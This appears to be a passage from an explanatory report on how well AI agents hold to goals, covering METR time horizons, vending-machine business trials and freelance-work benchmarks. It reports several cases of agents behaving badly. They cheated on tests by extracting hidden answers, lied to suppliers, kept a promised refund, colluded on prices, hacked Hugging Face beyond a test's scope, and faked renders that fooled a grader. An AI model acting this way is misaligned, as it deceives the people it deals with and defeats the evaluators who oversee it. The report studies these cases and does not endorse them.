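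GPT-4's 3.5-minute horizon helps explain why AutoGPT disappointed people. A goal that would take a person two hours is 34 times as long as that horizon. If β was about 0.86, the logistic curve gives GPT-4 a 5% chance of achieving it. Many of the goals that people gave AutoGPT, such as running a marketing campaign, would take a person days or weeks, which is evidently far beyond the length of task that GPT-4 could handle in any scaffold METR had tried. The GAIA scores roughly agree with the curve. People needed an average of 6.8 minutes for a Level 1 question, and the curve predicts a 36% success rate for tasks of that length. GPT-4 scored 30% with plugins that a person had chosen, and 14% inside AutoGPT. The match with the plugin score may be partly luck, since GAIA's questions are mostly about looking things up and METR's tasks are mostly about software.

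Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, or roughly tripled each year. *METR Time Horizons* gives a more recent rate of about tenfold per year and forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of companies' spending on computation.

From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon grew at least 270-fold in about three years. METR used fairly plain scaffolds throughout, and the commercial ones it tested did no better, so most of the growth must come from the models. This supports Bengio's implied prediction in 2023 that a better model would make a better agent. But developers had also trained the later models to act, and METR's series can't separate the effect of that training from that of greater general ability.

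### Why small gains lengthen runs

LeCun's formula can also explain why time horizons grew so fast. Solving it for the number of steps that an agent completes half the time gives

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e).

| Steps without a fatal mistake | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task an agent can finish. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which measured how well models carry out many steps in a row in a synthetic task, is named for this effect. Gains per step can look smaller with every new model while the gains in task length grow. The formula that LeCun presented as a reason to give up on language models also gives reason to expect rapid progress from modest improvements,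 as long as the error rate keeps falling.

It is less clear how much more useful an agent is when its horizon doubles. According to a comment on the forum post *How to game the METR plot*, Opus 4.5 completed about 75% of METR's original tasks and GPT-5 about 70%, and this 5-point difference gave Opus 4.5 a horizon twice as long. The commenter doubted that Opus 4.5 was twice as good a software engineer, or that anyone would call a person who passed 75% of the tasks three times as good as one who passed 65%. Measuring in time has the advantage that a doubling has a definite meaning, but the horizon measures the length of tasks, not the usefulness of the agent.

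### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed an even simpler account of METR's data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests that an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute that a person would need for the task. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is then

2^(−t/h),

and h is a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. An agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Under this model, GPT-4 failed in 18% of the minutes and Mythos Preview fails in at most 0.07%. Ord took the rough fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

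A logistic curve has two adjustable numbers, but Ord's has only one, so it makes a prediction that METR's data can contradict. The length of task that an agent completes 80% of the time should be

ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322

times its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 59 minutes implies 19 minutes at 80%, and METR measured 15. Ord considered this close enough, given how noisy the data were. But Kwa and colleagues report that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while Ord's ratio makes them only about three times shorter.

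The prediction was much further off for Claude Opus 4.5. On the original tasks, the model's 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes. A constant failure rate would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. At that constant rate, the agent would fail 6% of 27-minute tasks, instead of the 20% given by the fitted curve.

Some of this gap may be statistical noise. The 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If the true value were at the bottom of this range, it would imply an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, not far above the measured 27 minutes.

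Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 20 hours on the other half. Overall, it would succeed on 50% of tasks that are about 118 minutes long and 80% of tasks that are about 21 minutes long. The ratio of the shorter length to the longer is 0.18, well below the 0.322 for a single half-life, even though the failure rate stays constant during each task. A wider spread of difficulty would lower the ratio further.

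METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success had been 50% on every one of these tasks, only about 3% of them would have had the same result six times in a row. A 50% time horizon therefore partly reflects which tasks an agent can do, and only partly how often it makes mistakes on the ones it can.

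The shortfall is evidence against a single constant failure rate for all tasks of a given length, but it can't show that an agent's failure rate changes as the agent works, or whether agents recover from mistakes.

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), gave up the constant rate after Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data. Hamilton added a second number, k, to Ord's formula, which becomes

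2^(−(t/h)^k).

This is Ord's original model when k is 1. If k is below 1, the risk of failure is highest at the start and falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every AI model, about 0.6 for most of them, and about 0.37 for people. Newer AI models had lower failure rates overall, but their k had hardly changed.

With a k of 0.6, the 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 would be 44 minutes. This is closer to the measured 27 minutes, which would need a k of about 0.48. Ord had therefore expected the model's k to be nearer the human value, and was puzzled that Hamilton's estimate was close to those for other agents. He thought noise might explain the discrepancy.

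A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces a k below 1 even if agents don't become steadier as they work, as Ord pointed out in 2025. The hard tasks cause most of the early failures, so the tasks still running later are mostly easy. The value is lower for people, which might be because they are better at correcting earlier mistakes, but METR's human data also combine people of different abilities, which would lower k too.

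The curves give similar results near the 50% horizon but very different results far from it. The table below compares Ord's two models with a logistic curve whose 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon.

| Task length, as a multiple of the 50% horizon | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 93% | 84% | 88% |
| 1/3 | 79% | 70% | 72% |
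| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 6% | 20% | 23% |
| 34 (a two-hour task for GPT-4) | 1 in 21 billion | 0.3% | 5% |

All three curves predict that GPT-4 would almost certainly fail at a two-hour task, so the explanation of AutoGPT's failures doesn't depend on which curve is used. The choice does affect predictions about very reliable agents. Hamilton's curve and the logistic curve fit the data about equally well, but the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long on Hamilton's curve as on the logistic. Ord concludes that nobody knows how long a task agents can finish 99 times out of 100, although much useful work requires at least this reliability. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

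### Few long tasks, and tidy ones

METR has the fewest tasks at the longest lengths. *How to game the METR plot* (December 2025) reports that the original set had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range in which the leading models' horizons fell for most of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, but METR put its horizon at 59 minutes because it failed all of the two-to-four-hour tasks, about six in total and mostly cybersecurity contests. The post's author suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model on such contests for safety reasons.

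The topics of the tasks are public, and many are in areas that AI companies were already training models for. A company could therefore raise a model's time horizon by training it on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. Completing one or two more tasks would raise the time horizon a lot.

The author also suspected that the exponential trend resulted from using a logistic curve. A METR employee replied that a different curve still gave an exponential trend, though it fitted some models badly. Another commenter estimated each horizon only from tasks of similar length, without assuming any overall curve, and found a similar trend with wider margins of error. The trend therefore seems more reliable than the estimate for any one model, and Kwa and colleagues also say they are more confident in it. Neither check addresses the choice of tasks.

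METR's tasks are also unusually tidy. They come with complete instructions and a program can mark the result, like the tasks developers use to train agents by reinforcement learning. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. At a given length, agents did worse on the messier tasks, although they were improving about as fast on these as on the tidier ones. They struggled particularly when they had no clear feedback or had to find information that nobody had pointed out. METR later found that agents performed substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

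The people who set the times were also new to each task. METR compared outside contractors with its own staff on problems in METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times would suggest. If the same ratio applied to Mythos Preview, its 16 hours would be one to three hours of work for someone who already knew the project. The ratio is probably smaller for long jobs, because a newcomer has time to learn the project.

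Long horizons on METR's tasks count against LeCun's formula as a practical limit, though they don't refute him, because he argued that language models do well at code since its sequences are predictable. An agent that completes a 16-hour programming task writes many thousands of tokens. If every error were fatal, as his formula assumes, an agent writing just 10,000 tokens would need an error rate of about one in 14,000 to succeed half the time. Either models have become extraordinarily accurate or, more plausibly, they make errors much more often than that and repair most of them.

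### When the agent cheats

A time horizon also depends on what counts as finishing a task. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, to get a better result. In one task, the model added code to its intermediate submissions that exposed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

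METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR usually counts attempts that involve cheating as failures. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, this puts GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Mythos, whereas a 270-hour task is nearly seven working weeks long.

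None of the ways of scoring cheating runs is satisfactory. Counting a cheating run as a failure underestimates the agent if it could have done the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the agent with work it didn't do. Leaving these runs out, which seems fairer, left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the upper limit of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

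METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI supplied those scores and had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

The cheating is also evidence about goal-directedness. Finding the hidden answer can take several well-chosen steps, and an agent that takes them is using its abilities to get a high score rather than to achieve the goal it was given. Reinforcement learning may encourage this because it rewards whatever passes the check, though METR did not establish a cause. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and a task's exact wording can also affect how often a model cheats. If so, a tester could change a model's measured time horizon by rewriting the instructions.

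## Agents left to run a business, and whether they keep to a goal

METR's tasks have a clear end and a result that a program can mark, but running a shop has neither. The owner has to keep buying, pricing and restocking for months, and the results depend partly on suppliers and customers. In 2025 Andon Labs, an AI safety company, began testing agents on this kind of work, first in a simulation and then, with Anthropic, in a real office shop.

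### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It goes bankrupt if it can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. No part of the job is hard by itself. The agent searches the web for products and wholesalers, orders by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and collects the cash.

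The scaffold is a simple loop that gives the model the last 30,000 tokens of its history at every step. The agent can save older information in a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries, or a database that it searches by similarity, as AutoGPT did. A second agent acts as a human helper who fills the machine and empties the cash box on request. Most actions take between five minutes and five hours of simulated time, and the agent can skip to the next morning. If the model replies without using a tool, the scaffold sends a standard message telling it to continue its mission.

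GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, using information about real wholesalers. A formula determines what customers buy. For each product, GPT-4o sets a reference price, a normal level of sales and a price elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to the price. If the reference price is $2 and the elasticity is 1.5, raising the price to $2.40 would cut sales by about 30%, from ten cans a day to seven. The program then adjusts sales for the weekday, the season, the weather and the variety of products on offer.

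The score is the agent's net worth at the end of a run, including unsold stock at its wholesale price. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and most runs used around 25 million tokens. For comparison, one person with no preparation did the same job for five hours through a chat window.

| | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
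| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with more than twice as much as the person, but the person got through only 67 simulated days and so had less time to earn. Claude sold nothing in its worst run, while in its best it tracked each product's daily sales and worked out that it sold more at weekends.

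### How the first agents broke down

Most of the breakdowns began when the agent told its helper to load goods that had not yet arrived. It gave this instruction on the morning of the expected delivery date in the supplier's confirmation, but the goods often arrived later that day, so the helper reported an error. The agent could have avoided this by waiting for the email announcing the delivery.

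One Sonnet agent instead declared the business closed. When the $2 fee continued to leave its account, which still held $476, it wrote to the FBI to report a financial cybercrime. The scaffold kept prompting it to continue, and it kept replying that there was no business to run. A Claude 3.5 Haiku agent checked its storage only once, before its goods arrived, and accused the supplier of taking its money and sending nothing. It wrote to the supplier every day, shortening its deadline for legal action from 30 days to one second. An o3-mini agent began describing its tool calls in ordinary sentences instead of making them, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the run ended.

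Agents that went off course usually didn't recover, but a few did. One based on Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote hundreds of useless messages, then noticed the date on a delivery email and started selling again.

Backlund and Petersson argue that a full context window did not cause the agents' breakdowns. Across nine models, they found a correlation of only 0.167 between the day an agent's 30,000-token history filled up and the day it stopped selling. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation is 0.81. That model's average and worst results are identical, which suggests it had only one run. Even the higher correlation would not prove that a full history causes breakdowns, because an agent that gets through more simulated days per message will reach both points later.

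Two other results are more convincing. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its history had filled up, and GPT-4o mini did worse with 60,000 tokens of history than with 10,000. A longer memory would probably not have kept these agents from failing.

### A real shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 that ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit and avoid a negative balance. It could search the web, send emails, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers over Slack. Andon Labs employees restocked the shop for an hourly fee and also played the wholesaler, though the agent wasn't told about this second role. The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately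 tried to make the agent misbehave.

Claudius did some things well. It quickly found suppliers for a Dutch chocolate milk, set up a pre-order service after a customer suggested one, and refused requests for harmful products. But it lost money. It passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

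Claudius also gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

One afternoon, Claudius invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee, and overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person at the address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning, 1 April, it promised to wear a blue blazer and a red tie while delivering products. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Claudius soon recorded in its notes an imaginary meeting in which security explained the confusion as an April Fool's joke, and then it went back to work. Anthropic does not know what set this off or how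 the agent recovered.

Anthropic blamed many of the business mistakes on the scaffold, which lacked careful prompts, good search tools and a system for keeping track of customers. It also suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. If so, the kind of training that had made AutoGPT possible handicapped Claudius, because a shopkeeper has to refuse many requests.

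According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), agents were by then running seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with people still doing the physical work. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published that December, describes a second phase of the office experiment. The business did better, but the cause is unclear. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) notes that the new phase introduced a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and new roles at once.

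Having one agent supervise another did not prevent failure in a similar trial at a newspaper, reported by Futurism, a technology news site. One agent ran a vending kiosk and a second acted as its chief executive. The business started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. A supervisor built on a similar model may be open to the same persuasion as the agent it supervises.

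### The scores of 2026

The simulation gives a better idea of what newer models contributed. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that lasts a simulated year and scores agents only on the money in the bank at the end. Suppliers may overcharge or switch products after a sale, deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agents also have better tools for notes and reminders, so their scores can't be compared with the first version's, but every model in the new version does the same job with the same tools.

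The newest scores come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published on 24 September, and from the leaderboard as it stood that month. Each score is an average of five or six runs.

| Model | Final bank balance | Multiple of the $500 it started with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 28.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22.4 |
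| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 21.9 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | 19.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18.5 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | $8,314 | 16.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | 16.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 10.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | 0.07 |

TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, made $8,018, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2. Seven months later, GPT-6 Astra made nearly twice as much as Opus 4.6. Progress has been uneven, since Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5. But the rise from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.7 is hard to attribute to anything except the model.

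The best agents have also largely overcome the drop in tool use that ruined the early runs. In the first version, every leading model used its tools much less after about 120 days. According to Andon Labs, the best models on the new version use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of getting worse. They also all get low prices, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers.

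The agents are still far from expert performance. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, four times GPT-6 Astra's result. Nobody appears to have earned this amount in the simulation, though, and the one person who tried the first version did worse than Sonnet.

It is also hard to tell from a bank balance why an agent did well. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a benchmark with machines at several sites, criticizes tests that score only the final outcome for this reason. It lists many similar simulations, including ones of online shops, a supermarket and a cross-border business. Some of these now also record what an agent gained or lost from each action.

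LeCun's doubts about language models are a reason to test agents on work that depends on other people's behaviour over weeks. Vending-Bench 2 is only a partial test of this, because its customers follow a formula and language models write the suppliers' emails. An agent that has learned to bargain with a language model might do worse against an experienced salesman. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that an agent based on a language model must lose track of its goal over a long job.

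### Goals and prompts

All these agents got their goal from a prompt. The Vending-Bench 2 prompt tells the agent to maximise its profits and says it will be "judged solely on" its bank account balance. So one could say that the agent has no goal and is only following instructions.

But the prompt leaves most of the methods to the agent. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid one supplier by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its usual prices. In another run it paid $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched the false price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then kept the money, reasoning that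 "every dollar matters".

These are steps towards a goal that someone else set, which Bengio's definition of an autonomous goal-directed entity explicitly allows. The model may only be predicting what a ruthless trader would write, but a supplier that cuts its prices because of a false quote loses the same amount whether or not that is the case.

Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra made the most money without ever lying. GPT-6 Sol lied and kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for. In a variant of the test where several agents sell at the same location, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price-fixing cartel in all six of its games, but Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

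### How much of its ability an agent uses

A high score shows that an agent is capable, but a low one can mean either that it lacks an ability or that it has the ability and does not use it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt and colleagues, 2025) measures goal-directedness in a way that separates the two. In simplified form, the measure is

(result achieved − result without trying) / (result its abilities allow − result without trying).

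Suppose an agent would pay $1.50 per can if it bought from the first supplier it found. In a separate test of its search skills, it finds a supplier that charges $1.00. While running the business, it searches briefly and pays $1.40. It has saved 10 cents out of a possible 50, so its goal-directedness on this task is 0.2. An agent that could not find a price below $1.40 would score 1 for the same purchase, because it saved as much as it was able to.

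Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks that required several abilities at once. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed, meaning that they did worse on the whole task than their abilities allowed.

The shops provide similar examples. Claudius could explain why its discounts were foolish but kept giving them. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee from the simulation, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before. Instead, it tended to get stuck waiting for the next day, even though it was still instructed to make money.

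The measure has a weakness, because combining several abilities may itself be an ability. An agent that searches well when searching is its only task might search badly when it also has to manage stock, prices and emails, and the formula would count this as a lack of goal-directedness. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the related problem that consistent failure may reflect limited ability.

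That study started with ordinary capability tests and then changed the agent's surroundings in controlled ways. The agent coped well with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with tasks in which it first had to reach an intermediate goal. It did worse on harder tasks, and irrelevant cues that looked like goals could distract it. The researchers also used probes, simple programs that try to read information from a network's internal activity, to look for the goal before and after the model reasoned. A successful probe would show that the model represents its goal internally, but not that this representation controls what it does.

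### Drifting away from a goal

An agent may start with the right goal and later pursue a different one. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways this can happen. In one, something in the agent's surroundings leads it to pursue a competing goal. In the other, the agent works on an intermediate goal for some time and then fails to return to the original one. For example, a shop agent might cut its electricity use to raise profits, then keep cutting it even when the spoiled food costs more than the electricity saved.

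Arike and colleagues measured how far an agent drifted from its goal by comparing its choices with those it made in neutral conditions. All the agents they tested tended to drift more when they had to keep adapting over a long run, and when the researchers pressured them to abandon the goal. Some agents kept to the goal much better than others, and these differences were related to how capable the agents were.

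Further experiments suggested that the agents drifted from their goals because, as the context window filled up, they became more likely to continue whatever pattern they found in it. The goal is a few lines at the top of the prompt, while the record of recent actions may fill hundreds of pages. The same tendency may also explain why AutoGPT kept searching for the same missing price, and why GPT-4o mini ran its vending machine better with a shorter history. A follow-up, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), used the same code and concluded that contextual pressure can undermine an agent's goals.

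A scaffold can repeat the goal in every prompt, as BabyAGI did, but this only adds a few lines to the text the model reads. GPT-6 Astra's steady year of trading suggests that newer models resist drift much better in an ordinary business. It is weaker evidence about what they would do if someone tried to draw them away from the goal.

### Whether there is an agent to have the goal

Perrier and Bennett (2025) make a more basic objection in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*. They argue that a system must meet four conditions before anyone can credit it with goals: an observer must be able to tell it apart from its surroundings, it must remain the same agent during a run, it must remain the same agent from one run to the next, and it must not contradict itself in what it says and does.

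They argue that agents built on language models struggle to meet these conditions for four reasons. A model keeps no record of its own between calls, its output is partly random, and a small change in wording can change its behaviour a great deal. It also deals with the world only through text, so it acts on descriptions that may leave out or distort something important.

A scaffold reduces these problems, but Perrier and Bennett think it cannot remove them. Its memory only adds text to the next prompt, and the model may contradict or ignore that text. Two agents can share one model and some of the same notes, which makes it hard to draw a boundary between them. Perrier and Bennett suggest that the instability comes with versatility, since a system rigid enough to have a stable identity would be less able to take on new tasks.

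The early shops fit this description well. For most of a day, Claudius was confused about what it was. Among Sonnet agents running the same model with the same instructions, one found that weekends were busier and another reported its own daily fee to the FBI.

Perrier and Bennett also consider the reply that identity doesn't matter as long as the system does its job. They accept that how much the problem matters is largely an empirical question, and that it may matter little in some uses. But they expect unpredictable agents to cause serious trouble in complex, high-stakes plans. They add that people and companies also change, but that a person's identity doesn't depend on how others describe them, and a company's rests on stable legal practices.

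The later results favour the reply, at least for this kind of work. Andon Labs gives GPT-6 Astra's average with a margin of $1,074 either way, about 7%, so different runs of the same agent apparently now produce similar results. The models' behaviour has become much steadier even though the problem of identity remains unsolved. They still keep no memory between calls, deal only in text and produce partly random output.

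The objection is stronger for promises. When Opus 4.6 agreed to a refund and then withheld it, it acted consistently with its aim of making a profit but not with what it had agreed to. Customers also need it to keep its agreements. But in judging how dangerous a system is, it matters more whether the system keeps acting to bring about a result, whatever a philosopher would call this.

### From giving up to going too far

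In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents went far beyond what a test of their hacking skills permitted and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports that OpenAI slowed its development of frontier models afterwards.

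The typical failure between 2023 and 2025 was too little persistence. AutoGPT got stuck in loops, GPT-4o submitted a guess, and the Sonnet agent closed a business that had $476 in the bank. By 2026 some agents kept going past a limit that should have stopped them. In 2025 the scaffold's standard message to continue could not get the Sonnet agent back to work, but in 2026 a similar message was enough to make GPT-6 Astra solve a CAPTCHA that it had first left to the user.

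An agent can be persistent and wrong at any level of ability. Haiku, for example, threatened its supplier for weeks over goods that were already in storage. But persistent agents are now competent enough to do damage. Reinforcement learning may encourage overreach, as it may encourage cheating, if the reward doesn't account for the limits an agent crossed to earn it.

Developers may be able to train models not to overreach without making them less persistent. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without the safeguards of the public product, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. Because OpenAI designed the test itself and modelled it on a known failure, the result is weak evidence that the model respects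 limits nobody has thought to test.

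## Agents at paid work and research

A high score in a simulated business doesn't show that anyone would pay for an agent's work. Companies have advertised agents as workers since at least 2024, when the start-up Cognition announced Devin as an autonomous software engineer, but customers can't learn from an announcement how much of a job the product will finish alone. One way to measure this is to give agents jobs that people have already been paid to do and compare the results.

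### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) did this with 240 projects, most of them from the freelancing website Upwork. The researchers work at the Center for AI Safety and at Scale AI, a company that tests AI systems. They recruited 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours through the site, and paid them about $41 for each past job they handed over. Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and the professional's finished version. Typical projects are architectural plans, animated advertisements, 3D models of products, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

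The researchers left out physical work, work in teams, anything that required talking to the client, and work whose results take a long time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. These exclusions probably make the test easier than freelancing, since much of a freelancer's job is finding out what the client wants. But the researchers also excluded back-end programming, which evaluators couldn't easily judge in a web browser and which agents tend to do well. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

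The researchers first tried scoring each project against a checklist, but a design could meet every item and still look amateurish. So they asked evaluators to compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Three evaluators judged each project independently, and the majority decided. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's.

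The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but two people who each accepted a random 3% of the work would agree 94% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. However, the researchers checked all the accepted work again, so the successes are probably real.

The best agent in October 2025 was Manus, a commercial product, which succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Agents based on Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each succeeded on 2.1%, and one based on GPT-5 on 1.7%. Manus's six projects were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, so they were cheaper than average.

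Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' work, missing parts in 35.7%, and corrupt or empty files in 17.6%. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In other projects, a house looked different from one picture to the next. The successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and simple interactive charts. Mazeika and colleagues think many failures happened because the agents could not check their own work, especially when checking meant looking at a 3D model or playing a game.

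### From 2.5% to 15.8%

By July 2026 the best score was 16.1%, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*. The Decoder explains that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 earned this score on only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the test was complete. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a slightly lower score, 15.8%. The table combines this score with those from Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and converts each percentage into a number of projects.

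| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus 1.0 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Better models are only part of the explanation. For the three newest models, the researchers switched to Claude Code and Codex and added a tool for using a mouse and keyboard. Each agent had up to 24 hours per project and a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs. The spending limit rose from $30 per project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. The researchers also added a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The Center found this especially useful but doesn't report scores without it. Since Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 had much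 the same setup, most of the difference in their results probably comes from the model.

Even the best agent is not clearly cheaper than a person. If Fable 5 used its full $150 on every project, each success would cost

$150 / 0.158 ≈ $949,

compared with an average price of $633 for the professional's work. The true cost is lower, because most projects did not reach the limit. However, the client would also have to find the one good result among about six.

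Flawed work is hard to detect automatically. The Center built an AI judge that opened the files and compared them as a client would, and adjusted it to match people's verdicts on earlier models' work. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to model a bathroom and produce realistic pictures of it. Its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D model to notice this, which takes skills that the agents themselves lack. A developer who used a judge like this for reinforcement learning could reward faked pictures.

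The Center also found that agents did no worse, and perhaps slightly better, on projects that took people longer. So the time-horizon curve, which fits METR's software tasks reasonably well, fits these projects badly. The type of work clearly matters a lot. Current models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly. With at most 38 successes per model, though, a modest decline with project length could be hard to detect.

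Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, caution that even high scores on such tests would not mean that agents could do whole jobs, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. The index also doesn't measure what is happening to freelancers. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, reports that demand for freelance work is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and more hours. These findings are about the people clients hire, and both companies have a commercial interest in them.

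### How much people let agents do

The index measures what agents can finish alone, but how much they do alone in practice also depends on their users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with the company's models, many of them in Claude Code. Anthropic produced the figures itself and used Claude to classify much of the data.

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and changed little. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was steady across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. People may have come to trust the agent more or given it larger tasks.

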